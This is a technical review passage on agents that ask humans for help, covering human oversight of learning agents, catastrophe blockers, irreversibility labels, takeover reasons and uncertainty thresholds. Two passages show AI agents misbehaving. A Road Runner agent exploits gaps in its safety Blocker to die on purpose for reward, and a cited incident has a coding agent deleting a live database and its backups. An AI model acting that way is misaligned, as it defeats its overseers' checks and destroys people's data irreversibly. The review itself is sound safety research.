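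Kosoy's proof requires a teacher who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking an optimal action in every state. Such a teacher can still earn poor rewards. For example, a teacher who acts at random qualifies if every action is safe. Kosoy's agent can therefore become much better than its teacher, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent will do nearly as well as the teacher. If rewards about a million steps ahead still matter to Kosoy's agent, the bound on lost reward is on the scale of 32,000 and the typical number of delegations is on the scale of 32, ignoring constant factors. Both also grow roughly as the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2, so going from 10 hypotheses to 1,000 multiplies them by about a thousand. The proof also requires finite numbers of states and actions.

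*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent whose list of world-models can be infinite. The agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result among them. Suppose the arm assigns 90% probability to a model in which quick swings are safe and 8% to one in which they break vases. If β is 0.85, the arm considers only the first model and swings quickly, but if β is 0.95, it considers both and carries the vase slowly.

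This agent decides whether to defer by drawing one world-model and one guess about the teacher's policy from its beliefs. It defers if the guessed policy's value in that world-model exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also defers if every available action has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the teacher's, and that its probability of deferring to the teacher approaches zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that hasn't happened before, even if nobody has told it that the event is bad. For any such event, the agent's list of models includes one that matches the real world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Observations made before the event can't rule this model out. If β is high enough, the model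 stays in the set the agent considers, so any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero.

The chance that this protection fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the agent's initial belief in that gloomy model. If the initial belief is 0.1%, guaranteeing a chance of failure below 1% requires β to be above 0.99999. The protection applies only to events without precedent, so it no longer covers smashing vases once the owner has smashed one. The results also don't show how quickly requests become rare, and the calculations are impossible in practice except with very simple sets of models.

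| | Asks when | Needs from the teacher | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plaut and colleagues (2025)** | No similar state has an answer with the same action, or at random | A policy from a known, learnable class | Reward close to the teacher's, with requests becoming rare |
| **Kosoy** | A remaining hypothesis implies the teacher would never take the action | No traps, and some chance of an optimal action | Reward close to the best possible, with few requests |
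| **Cohen and Hutter** | The teacher might do much better than the agent's worst case, or every worst case is zero | A policy the agent considers possible, and no catastrophes | Eventually at least the teacher's reward, and probably no unprecedented events caused by the agent |

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) adapts the pessimistic approach to limit how far a trained agent can depart from trusted human behaviour, using a pessimistic imitator that asks for help. The paper acknowledges that a continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback.

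### What has to hold outside the proofs

The distance-based guarantees assume that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. In their example, two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, probably carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description would have to place them far apart. Likewise, if the arm's camera can't see a hairline crack, a damaged vase looks identical to a sound one, and the arm lifts it without asking. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that practical detectors of unfamiliar situations can miss hazards, and that their false alarms can teach operators to ignore them.

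The teacher also has to be safe, because most of these guarantees are relative to the teacher. An owner who drops 1% of vases has a 63% chance of breaking at least one in a hundred, and an arm that matched this record would have no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no teacher is almost always safe. It also matters what the agent asks the teacher to do. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions even if they would never carry it out themselves. This is a problem if the teacher only approves or rejects the agent's plans, but not if the teacher chooses the action.

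Finally, the proofs assume that the teacher answers before anything else happens. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that has no teacher and can either follow an existing policy or abstain for a reward of zero. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. If extreme situations are common enough, an agent that always acts at the first step can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is far from any familiar one, no algorithm can safely learn where acting is worthwhile, so the agent should keep abstaining. Their cautious algorithm acts only near familiar situations, and its average loss approaches zero when situations are always drawn from the same distribution. This works only if the agent has a safe way to do nothing, which a car in fast traffic may lack.

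## Having people mark what is dangerous

An agent that estimates its chance of failure needs a definition of failure, which depends on what people care about. A chipped mug may matter to one owner but not to another. A designer can ask people to forbid actions, to point out states the agent can't get out of, or to rate how bad an outcome would be. People can also take over when they want to, while the system records when they do.

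| What the person marks | Example with the arm | What the mark leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **Forbidden action** | Swinging a vase quickly | How bad the result would be |
| **Irreversible state** | A mug has rolled out of reach | Whether anyone minds |
| **Severity** | Mug 2 out of 5, vase 5 out of 5 | How likely the loss is |
| **Takeover** | The owner grabs the controls | Why the owner did it |

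People can mark danger in several ways, which take different amounts of work. To forbid an action in time, a person has to spot it before the agent carries it out. They can point out irreversible states afterwards, and a single severity rating can cover all objects of one kind, such as every vase in a house. When a person takes control from the agent, the takeover itself serves as a mark and needs no extra labelling, but it is the hardest kind to interpret.

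### Blocking actions in three video games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train agents that never cause a catastrophe, even while learning. They counted an action as catastrophic if the person watching the agent found it unacceptable under any circumstances. For example, a car that is learning to drive may go too slowly, but it may not hit a pedestrian.

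Their scheme extends the blocking that Abel and colleagues illustrated with lava pits:

1. A person watches a new agent play a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. When the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty.
2. The system stores every state and proposed action, with a label for whether the person blocked it. An image classifier called the Blocker then learns to predict these labels.
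3. The Blocker replaces the person, and the agent trains at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The Blocker scores each action and blocks any that score above a threshold. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions but makes missed catastrophes less likely, and raising it until the agent can learn the game.

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose an event in each game to treat as one. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 of these catastrophes in every game.

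| Game | Chosen catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| **Pong** | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| **Space Invaders** | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| **Road Runner** | The character dies on Level 1 | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

The agents still learned to play well. Saunders and Sastry personally watched the agents and chose catastrophes that a person can prevent at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would have been harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier. A bad grip on a vase can cause a similar problem if the vase slips only when the arm reaches the shelf.

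Penalties alone didn't work as well as blocking. A comparison agent received large penalties for catastrophes, but nothing blocked it after the human phase, and it kept causing them at a low rate in all three games. In Pong, the cause seems to have been forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The blocked agent still attempted about one catastrophe per hundred games, and the attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off both its learning and its random choices. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place after training.

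The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. Road Runner was harder because an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of Level 1 than by playing Level 2. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The death rate rose almost to the level seen without oversight, presumably because this position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples.

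Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which still amounts to about 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames. An agent that gains from a catastrophe will keep finding gaps in the labels, so a Blocker that is right about nearly every ordinary frame can still fail badly.

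### Why careful agents are expensive to label

Saunders and colleagues estimate the watching time C as

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs for each observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic example. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours of human time.

The new Pong agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone, so examples came quickly. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Careful behavior would also slow the collection of examples from the glassware arm. If each carry takes 30 seconds, an observer would need about 50 hours to see 120 near-drops from quick swings, which fail 2% of the time, and 1,000 hours to see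 that many from slow carries, which fail 0.1% of the time.

A person must also watch for longer when some dangers appear late in a task. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would need at least a year to watch those frames, and conclude that their method would not scale to such games.

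Some of this work can be avoided. In Space Invaders, the agent learned not to shoot the left-hand barrier and then stayed beside it, so it rarely went near the other two. Waiting for examples near those barriers would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right. They also suggest seeking out catastrophes, perhaps in a simulator, and having people explain what made an action catastrophic. An explanation takes longer than a yes or no, but the classifier might then need fewer examples.

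### Marking states the agent cannot leave

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) reduces the labelling by having people label states instead of actions. Its method, PAINT, is for agents that practise for long periods without someone resetting the scene after every attempt. A robot that has knocked a mug out of reach is in an irreversible state, even if a person could put the mug back in seconds.

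A person has to label only a few states in each run, because once the mug is out of reach, every later state is irreversible too, until someone helps. Each run therefore has at most one turning point, which the person can find by *binary search*. They look at the middle of the recording and say whether the robot could still have recovered. If it could, the turning point is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Each answer halves the part left to search, so a run of T steps needs about log₂ T answers, or 9 for 500 steps and 17 for 100,000. The person answers while resetting the scene, so they don't have to watch the run.

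PAINT uses the labels in two ways. First, it replaces the reward in an irreversible state with a value slightly below the lowest normal reward, R_min − ε. Since the agent can't leave, it would receive this value at every later step, so the Q-value of an action that leads there is

Q = (R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

If normal rewards are 0 or 1, ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, getting stuck is worth −10. An agent that never completes the task but stays free gets 0, so it learns that wasting time is better than getting stuck.

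A classifier learns from the labels to estimate how likely the current state is to be reversible. When the estimate falls below 0.5, the agent asks for a reset. It can first make random moves to collect more examples of irreversible states. The agent learned less efficiently in the maze without this step, but random moves by a robot arm could break nearby glassware.

Xie and colleagues tested PAINT on four simulated tasks:

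| Task | Irreversible event | Labels used | Resets requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maze** | Falling into a trench | 3,260 | Fixed schedule, every 500 steps |
| **Moving a mug** | Dropping it outside a boundary | 1,021 | 80 |
| **Inserting a peg** | Dropping it off the table | 2,083 | 124 |
| **Running robot** | Flipping onto its back | 8,748 | About 750 |

Methods that need a label at every step would have used 200,000 labels in the maze and 3 million for the running robot. In the mug and peg tasks, PAINT requested a reset about once every 25,000 steps, and less often as training went on. The mug task also started with 1,000 computer-generated examples of irreversible states, so its label count understates the information the agent received. In another maze test, the system requested a label only when the classifier was uncertain, and needed fewer than 100.

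The simulator supplied all the labels, but people would make mistakes. One wrong answer in a binary search sends the search to the wrong half of the run and can mislabel thousands of states. Xie and colleagues simulated such mistakes by making 20% of the labels wrong in certain parts of the maze, and compensated by asking about ten neighbouring states and taking the majority answer. The agent then succeeded 60% of the time when the wrong labels marked trenches as escapable, and 80% when they marked safe places as traps.

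In PAINT, the agent requests help only to be rescued. It relies on the penalty to learn to avoid getting stuck, but it has to get stuck before it can learn from the penalty. The classifier can also miss irreversible states that first appear late in training, which delays the request. In the maze, it also made the opposite error, marking almost everything off the route to the goal as irreversible. This kept the agent on course but would cause many false requests if the goal moved.

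### Irreversible for whom, and how bad?

Putting the mug out of reach is irreversible for the robot but not for its owner. The same ambiguity arises with software. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of language-model agents into five classes, from R0 for actions such as reading data to R4 for actions such as sending content to outsiders. An action counts as fully restorable only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent's user can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Even then, restoring an old copy of a file can erase work that a colleague has added since.

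Sufi reviewed the draft classes for 150 software tools and gave ratings for 148. Only 75 matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were higher than the draft. The review wasn't independent, because an AI system proposed most of the ratings and Sufi approved them in batches. The reasons for the differences are still useful. They included different assumptions about who might see a change, who could undo it and whether to count possible failures, which a label that just reads "irreversible" doesn't record.

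Irreversibility is also different from severity. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents built on its Claude models and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. Its example is an email to a customer, which can't be unsent but usually does no harm. The study therefore rated risk separately, from 1 for no consequences to 10 for substantial harm. Because Claude assigned the ratings, they show how such a scale works but not what people consider dangerous. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) instead bases its severity scale on whether an action is reversible, whether it affects other people and whether it gives someone new access.

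Such scales rank outcomes but don't measure how much worse one is than another. If a person rates the mug 2 and the vase 5, the arm can learn which to protect first, but not that the vase costs 25 times as much. The rule for when a request is worthwhile, p > q + c/L, depends on the size of the loss, L. A designer can assign an estimated loss to each level or set a separate threshold for asking at each one.

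### What makes people take over

Many systems learn from takeovers because they need no separate labelling. Researchers often develop these systems with simulated people, programs that decide when to intervene. One common version takes over when the robot's latest action is much worse than the best available one. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) compared this rule with what people do. Eight participants who knew how to operate robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot arm on three object-handling tasks, producing 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps.

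The researchers trained a separate, highly successful policy for each task and used its value function, V*, to score every state. Only finishing the task earned a reward, so V* shows how close the arm is to success. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state 50 steps from success has a value of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61.

The arm's latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. What differed was its progress over the previous k steps:

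progress = V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k})

Takeovers tended to follow periods when this value was flat or falling. Teegavarapu and colleagues used this pattern to build a simulated person who is more likely to take over when progress drops below a threshold. The best fit measured progress over nine steps and used a threshold of −0.158. Suppose the arm is 50 steps from success. If it is 41 steps away nine steps later, its progress is +0.06. If it instead knocks the object aside and ends up 85 steps away, its progress is −0.18, which is below the threshold. The simulated person therefore becomes more likely to take over after a clear setback, but not after every pause.

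The researchers tested the rule on human data they had not used to fit it:

| Takeovers predicted from | Predictions that were right | Real takeovers caught |
|---|---|---|
| **Recent progress** | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| **The latest action** | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| **Chance, at the human rate** | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Progress was the best predictor, but more than four in five of its predictions were still wrong. The study's protocol may also have favoured this result, because participants intervened when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. Nothing in the simulation could break, whereas the owner of a $500 vase might well react to a single bad move.

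People's corrections were often poor. The researchers compared the time to success after each human action with the time after the best action. The average ratio was 3.16 during takeovers, compared with 1.91 when people demonstrated the whole task. They also scored each takeover of k steps by its average progress:

progress per step = (1/k) × log_γ(V*(s_t) / V*(s_{t+k}))

A takeover scores 1 if each step brings the arm one step closer to success. A 20-step takeover that moves the arm from 50 steps away to 40 scores 0.5. In the study, 83% of takeovers scored below 1, and 30.1% scored below zero, which means the arm ended up further from success than when the person stepped in. The person's action was still better than the arm's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. A system that labels everything a person does during a takeover as correct will therefore learn many bad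 moves.

Q-OIL, the learning method in the paper, treats a person's corrections as hints. It gives the agent a small bonus for the steps the person controlled, to encourage it to explore similar actions. A second value estimate leaves out the bonus so that the agent doesn't also value the mistakes that made the person take over. On three tasks with a real robot arm and one supervisor, Q-OIL had success rates 10–50% higher than the alternatives and needed almost 30% less human effort.

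Teegavarapu and colleagues also checked whether simulated people lead to the same conclusions as real ones. Four participants supervised six learning methods on two tasks, for 48 runs in total. The researchers ranked the methods by final success rate, then repeated the comparison with three kinds of simulated people. The progress-based simulation produced the same ranking as the real participants. The simulation based on the latest action produced a different ranking that favoured HG-DAgger, the human-gated method tested earlier on a car, so a designer who relied on that simulation could have chosen the wrong method. However, the study had only four participants, and identical rankings don't mean the success rates were similar.

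### Recording why someone took over

If people may take over either because they see danger or because the agent is too slow, treating every takeover as a sign of danger can make the agent less safe. Suppose the glassware arm's owner takes over 100 times, 10 times because a piece is slipping and 90 times because the slow carry is taking too long. An arm that learns to avoid whatever precedes a takeover will replace slow carries with quick swings, which will raise its chance of dropping a piece from 0.1% to 2%.

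Drivers' behaviour shows that this is a realistic worry. Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, studied 17 people who commuted in Porsches with automatic speed control. After each intervention, the driver recorded a voice note explaining it. The 3,335 interventions, about one every 1.7 minutes, had these causes, with each driver weighted equally:

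| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| **Personal preference** | 53.7% |
| **Traffic the system wasn't designed to handle** | 27.7% |
| **Wrong sensor or map data** | 12.3% |
| **Other, accidental or unknown** | 6.0% |

The traffic cases included braking for red lights, which a safety trigger should learn from. But in more than a fifth of all interventions, the driver chose to exceed the speed limit on a straight road. A classifier trained on unexplained takeovers could learn that obeying the limit is dangerous. Drivers also differed, with six of them accounting for over 80% of the cases in which someone braked later than the system for a lower speed limit. Tesla users in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) disengaged the system because they expected it to fail, were in a hurry or enjoyed driving, and sometimes for no reason they could name.

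People also interrupt software agents for various reasons. In Anthropic's analysis of its coding agent, Claude Code, 32% of human interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people working with an agent on 400 web tasks. Participants stepped in to correct errors, break repetitive loops and add preferences they hadn't mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste. Some also took over early to prevent mistakes they couldn't undo, which is the kind of intervention a safety trigger most needs to capture.

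The absence of a takeover is also ambiguous. In Guo and colleagues' study, one group of participants hardly ever intervened, whatever the agent did. A system that counts every uninterrupted action as safe would learn from them that almost everything is safe. Sometimes nobody has time to react. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found no timely intervention in 60 of 695 incidents. In one of these, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. A log of takeovers would not flag that action as dangerous, so people have to mark such actions in advance or after an incident.

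Schwager and colleagues' labels have four parts: what the driver did, the situation, the reason and the behaviour the driver wanted. For one intervention, these were pressing the accelerator, a curve, personal preference and a higher speed. For an agent that has to decide when to ask, the reason matters most, because each one calls for a different response:

| Reason for the takeover | What the agent should change |
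|---|---|
| **Danger** | Ask before acting in similar situations |
| **No progress** | Ask for help once it is stuck |
| **Preference** | Do the task differently |
| **Impatience** | Work faster, but only where that is safe |

*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) makes a similar distinction for coding agents. It labels an action "redirect" if the agent could recover with advice, and "hard-pause" if it needs information, permission or preferences that only the user can supply. A language model assigns these labels using guidelines written by people. Their criterion is whether intervening would make the task more likely to succeed, so an action that completes the task but harms someone else would need a further label.

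Recording reasons takes some effort. Schwager and colleagues started with 26 drivers and excluded nine, partly because of poor voice notes, and the reason was still unknown for about 3% of the interventions they kept. A system could reduce the work by asking for a reason only after a takeover, with a single button for each answer. It should store "unknown" when the person doesn't answer, because guessing "danger" or "no danger" would bring back the original problem.

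## Measuring the agent's confidence

Once people have marked which outcomes count as failures, the agent still has to estimate p, the probability that it will cause one, to apply the rule for when a request is worth making. Few systems calculate p directly. Most calculate something easier, such as how clearly one action is better than the others, and ask for help when that number crosses a threshold. These substitutes depend on different features of a situation, so each misses some kinds of danger.

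### Confidence in the next action

Confidence-based autonomy treats the choice of action as a classification problem. As Chernova and Veloso (2009) explain in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, a classifier learns from the teacher's demonstrations which action belongs to which state. For each new state it returns an action and a confidence score c. The agent acts alone only if it passes two tests:

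- **Distance:** the nearest demonstrated state is closer than a limit, set at three times the average distance between neighbouring demonstrations.
- **Confidence:** c is above a threshold, set at the average confidence of the classifier's past mistakes.

If the arm's demonstrated grips are 2 cm apart on average, the arm asks for help whenever it is more than 6 cm from all of them. This distance test is necessary because a classifier can be highly confident far from any data. For instance, if the demonstrations form a ring, many classifiers are most confident in the empty middle.

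To set the confidence threshold, the system holds back some demonstrations and has the classifier predict the teacher's action in each. If the classifier wrongly predicts the quick swing three times, with scores of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.80, the average is 0.65, so the arm will ask before any quick swing that scores 0.65 or less. It would not ask before repeating the mistake that scored 0.80. Chernova and Veloso chose the average to keep a few noisy examples from dominating, and suggest the maximum for a more cautious agent. Each boundary between actions has its own threshold, since a score that is safe in one part of the task may be too low in another.

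The method was tested on a simulated highway, where a car moving at a fixed 60 mph had to steer around slower traffic. The simulator paused during each request for help.

| How the system chose demonstrations | Demonstrations | Time in collision after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher guessed what would help** | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| **Agent asked, one threshold** | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| **Agent asked, separate thresholds** | 504 | 1.9% |
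| **Teacher corrected mistakes** | 547 | 0% |
| **Agent asked and teacher corrected** | 703 | 0% |

With separate thresholds, the agent needed far fewer demonstrations than when the teacher guessed. But it stopped asking for help while it was still hitting other cars, usually by merging too close to them. It was confident in those merges, so only a teacher who was watching could correct them. When the method combined the agent's requests with the teacher's corrections, corrections made up 73% of the last 100 demonstrations.

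Of the two methods that produced collision-free driving after training, corrections alone used fewer demonstrations, but the car had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 when it could also ask for help. The combined method used about 150 more demonstrations, which Chernova and Veloso attribute to false requests, made in states where the agent would have acted correctly anyway. The only teacher in the study was one of its authors, so the results provide little evidence of how well other people would spot mistakes the agent makes confidently.

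### Disagreement among several estimates

A classifier's score comes from a single model, which may be wrong throughout a region where it had little training data. An alternative is to train several estimators of the same quantity and check whether they agree. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call their version Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice (RCMP). Its neural network has several output layers, or heads, that each estimate the Q-value of every action. The heads start from different random settings and can learn from different samples of the agent's experience. Their estimates move closer together as the agent gains experience of a state.

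The uncertainty μ of a state s is the variance of the heads' estimates, averaged over the available actions:

μ(s) = (1/|A|) Σ Var(Q₁(s, a), …, Q_h(s, a))

Here |A| is the number of actions, h is the number of heads, and the sum runs over all actions. With five heads, the arm's estimates might look like this:

| | Quick swing | Slow carry | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar mug** | 0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.0, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.003 |
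| **Unfamiliar mug** | 0.9, 0.1, −0.6, 0.7, 0.4 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.178 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the arm asks about the unfamiliar mug only.

Da Silva and colleagues tested RCMP in a small grid with holes and in the video game Pong, using programs as teachers. In the grid, it tied for the best total reward with Torrey and Taylor's rule, which uses the teacher's own Q-values, and in Pong it clearly did best. It also used less advice than the other advice-taking methods in both tasks, and stopped asking before using up its allowance. The number of heads matters, because with only two, the uncertainty sometimes jumped suddenly when the agent met new situations.

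The thresholds were fixed at 0.11 for the grid and 0.1 for Pong. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) object in *Ask-AC* that such thresholds depend on the size of the Q-values in each task, so a designer can't choose them without many experiments. For example, if the arm's designer recorded rewards in cents instead of dollars, every variance would be 10,000 times larger. The familiar mug would score about 30, so the arm would ask for help with everything.

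### Which uncertainty a teacher can reduce

RCMP is meant to pick out *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of information and shrinks as the agent collects data. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance in the world and remains however much data the agent has. An agent can separate the two if several heads each estimate the chance p of a failure. Its total uncertainty about whether the failure will happen is then

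p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of p between heads + average of p(1 − p) within heads

where p̄ is the average estimate. Suppose the arm has often carried one vase when it was wet, and has never seen another:

| | Estimated chance of a drop | Average | Between heads (epistemic) | Within heads (aleatoric) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wet vase** | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.09 |
| **Unfamiliar vase** | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 50% | 10% | 0.04 | 0.05 |

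The total is 0.09 in both cases, but a demonstration with the unfamiliar vase could show which heads are right, and the arm would use that knowledge on every later carry. Another demonstration of the same grip on the wet vase would teach the arm almost nothing.

A teacher can still prevent a loss that depends on chance, as with the wet vase, if their odds are better than the agent's. If the owner drops only 1% of wet vases, the arm should hand over, because its own 10% chance of dropping one is far above the 1.4% threshold for a $500 vase. So an agent that asks in order to learn should look at epistemic uncertainty, but one that asks in order to avoid harm should also count the uncertainty due to chance.

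What counts as chance also depends on what the agent can see. When a wall hides the side road at a junction, a self-driving car can't learn from experience whether another car is behind the wall this time, but a person who can see the side road can tell it.

### How widely the results could vary

In *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Singi, He and colleagues (2023) introduce HULA (Human-in-the-loop Uncertainty-aware Learning Agent), which measures how much the agent's return could vary if it carries on alone. They propose that the agent ask for help when this variance is high, because the result could then be anything from very good to very bad.

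The variance of the return R is the average of R² minus the square of the average. The agent already learns the average return as its Q-value. HULA adds a second estimate, M, for the average of R². The return is the immediate reward r plus the discounted return from the next state, γR′. Squaring that sum gives a target for M that the agent can calculate from one step of experience:

M(s, a) ← r² + 2γr Q(s′, a′) + γ² M(s′, a′)

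Var(R) = M(s, a) − Q(s, a)²

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action with the highest Q-value there. After each step, the agent moves M a fraction of the way towards the target, as in Q-learning. Singi and colleagues print the middle term without the factor r, but that is correct only when the reward is 1.

Suppose the arm is about to swing its last piece quickly, with a 2% chance of dropping it. For a vase, Q is −9.02 and M is 0.98 × 1² + 0.02 × 500², or about 5,001, so the variance is about 4,920. Its square root is about $70, compared with about $3 for a mug. This measure therefore depends on what is at stake, unlike a classifier's confidence in its action. It also gives an early warning. If the arm first has to shelve a mug without any risk, and γ is 0.9, the variance is already about 3,985 one step before the vase.

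HULA needs no teacher during training, but it can learn M only from the results it experiences, including failures. The experiments used simulated grids, where failures do no real harm. In two of them the floor was slippery, so the agent's chosen move worked only 45% of the time and otherwise sent it in a random direction, while the expert's moves always worked. In another grid the agent saw only a 5 × 5 patch around itself, and different places could look the same.

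Singi and colleagues compared HULA with an agent that learned when to call the expert by paying a penalty for each call. That agent made about 70,000 calls during training in the slippery grids. The comparison after training depended on the grid:

| Grid | Result with a limited number of calls |
|---|---|
| **Slippery, with traps** | About equal |
| **Slippery, with a risky shortcut** | The penalty-trained agent earned more |
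| **Limited view** | HULA earned more with three to eight calls, and about the same with more |

HULA did worse in the grid with the shortcut because it had trained alone. It learned to walk around the risky passage, while the other agent headed for the passage because it could call for help there. HULA's variance estimates were also poor in that grid, where it identified only one of the five states with the highest variance. In each of the other two grids, it identified four of the five.

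The measure has a more basic problem. If a task is worth 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, the variance is p(1 − p), which is the same for a 5% chance of success as for a 95% chance. Suppose a teacher would succeed 99% of the time:

| Agent's chance of success alone | Variance | Improvement if the teacher takes over |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 0.0475 | 94 points |
| **50%** | 0.25 | 49 points |
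| **95%** | 0.0475 | 4 points |

Variance is the same at a 5% chance of success as at 95%, so no variance threshold can make the agent ask for help at 5% but not at 95%. With a threshold of 0.1, it would ask when it had an even chance and carry on alone when it was almost sure to fail. Singi and colleagues argue that when variance is low, the agent is certain of the outcome and outside help has fewer ways to be useful. Their claim about help holds at 95% but not at 5%, and they don't discuss near-certain failure.

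A designer can easily fix this by having the agent ask when the variance is high *or* the Q-value is low, since HULA calculates both. Variance also doesn't distinguish good surprises from bad ones. A job that earns either $1 or $11 has the same variance as one that either earns $1 or loses $9, but only the second gives the owner a reason to step in.

*Uncertainty Comes for Free* (He, Cao and Ciocarlie, 2025), which shares two authors with HULA, applies a similar idea to robots that use a diffusion policy, which produces a movement by starting with random noise and removing it in stages. The robot uses the uncertainty in this process to decide when to ask for help. This help improved performance in simulation and in real-world tests.

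### Novelty and predicted failure

ThriftyDAgger estimates the agent's chance of success directly, so it can recognise likely failure. It also measures novelty, and the agent asks a human for help if either measure crosses its threshold.

To measure how novel a situation is, Hoque and colleagues train several copies of the robot's policy on different samples of the teacher's demonstrations and calculate the variance of the copies' actions. If five copies output lift heights of 10, 10, 11, 10 and 9 cm for a familiar mug, the variance is 0.4. If they output 4, 15, 9, 20 and 12 cm for an unfamiliar jug, it is about 29. Unlike RCMP, which compares its heads' estimates of how good an action is, this method compares the actions themselves.

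The second measure, risk, is

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q_G(s, a)

where Q_G is the discounted chance of reaching the goal if the robot continues alone. The system learns it much like an ordinary Q-value. The target is 1 if the current state is the goal, and otherwise γ times the value of the next state. Discounting means that risk isn't quite a probability of failure. If γ is 0.99, even a robot that is certain to succeed in 50 steps has a risk of 0.39. The number only has to rank dangerous states above safe ones, and Hoque and colleagues trust it only in familiar states.

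The supervisor chooses the share of steps on which the robot should ask for help, such as 1%, and the system sets each threshold at the value that 1% of the robot's past states exceeded. After 10,000 steps, for example, the risk threshold would be just below the 100 highest risks so far. The 1% applies to novelty and risk separately, so the total can approach 2%. In one test, novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

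The robot takes back control under stricter conditions than those for requesting help. Its proposed action must be close to what the human is doing, and its risk must be below the median for its past states. For example, a robot that asks for help when its risk rises above 0.8 might have to wait until the risk falls below 0.3 before taking back control. With a single threshold of 0.8, small changes in the scene could switch control back and forth several times in a few seconds.

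In simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Removing either measure made the trained robot worse:

| Method | Success alone, of 100 | Success with help, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **ThriftyDAgger** | 73 | 20 |
| **Without novelty** | 49 | 12 |
| **Without risk** | 49 | 18 |
| **HG-DAgger (human decides)** | 57 | 20 |

ThriftyDAgger's advantage over HG-DAgger came with more work for the teacher. People performed about 44 actions per successful training run, compared with 20 under HG-DAgger, largely because ThriftyDAgger is slow to take back control.

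Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three of these simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks, and participants found 33 pairs of cards and had to intervene 7.9 times. With LazyDAgger, an earlier agent-gated method that predicts how far the robot's action differs from the human's, the averages were 5.1 tasks, 21 pairs and 10 interventions. When participants watched all three robots and chose when to intervene, the robots again completed 5.1 tasks, even though participants had no card game to distract them. The study measured productivity, and failed attempts did no damage.

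### Thresholds that follow the agent's own record

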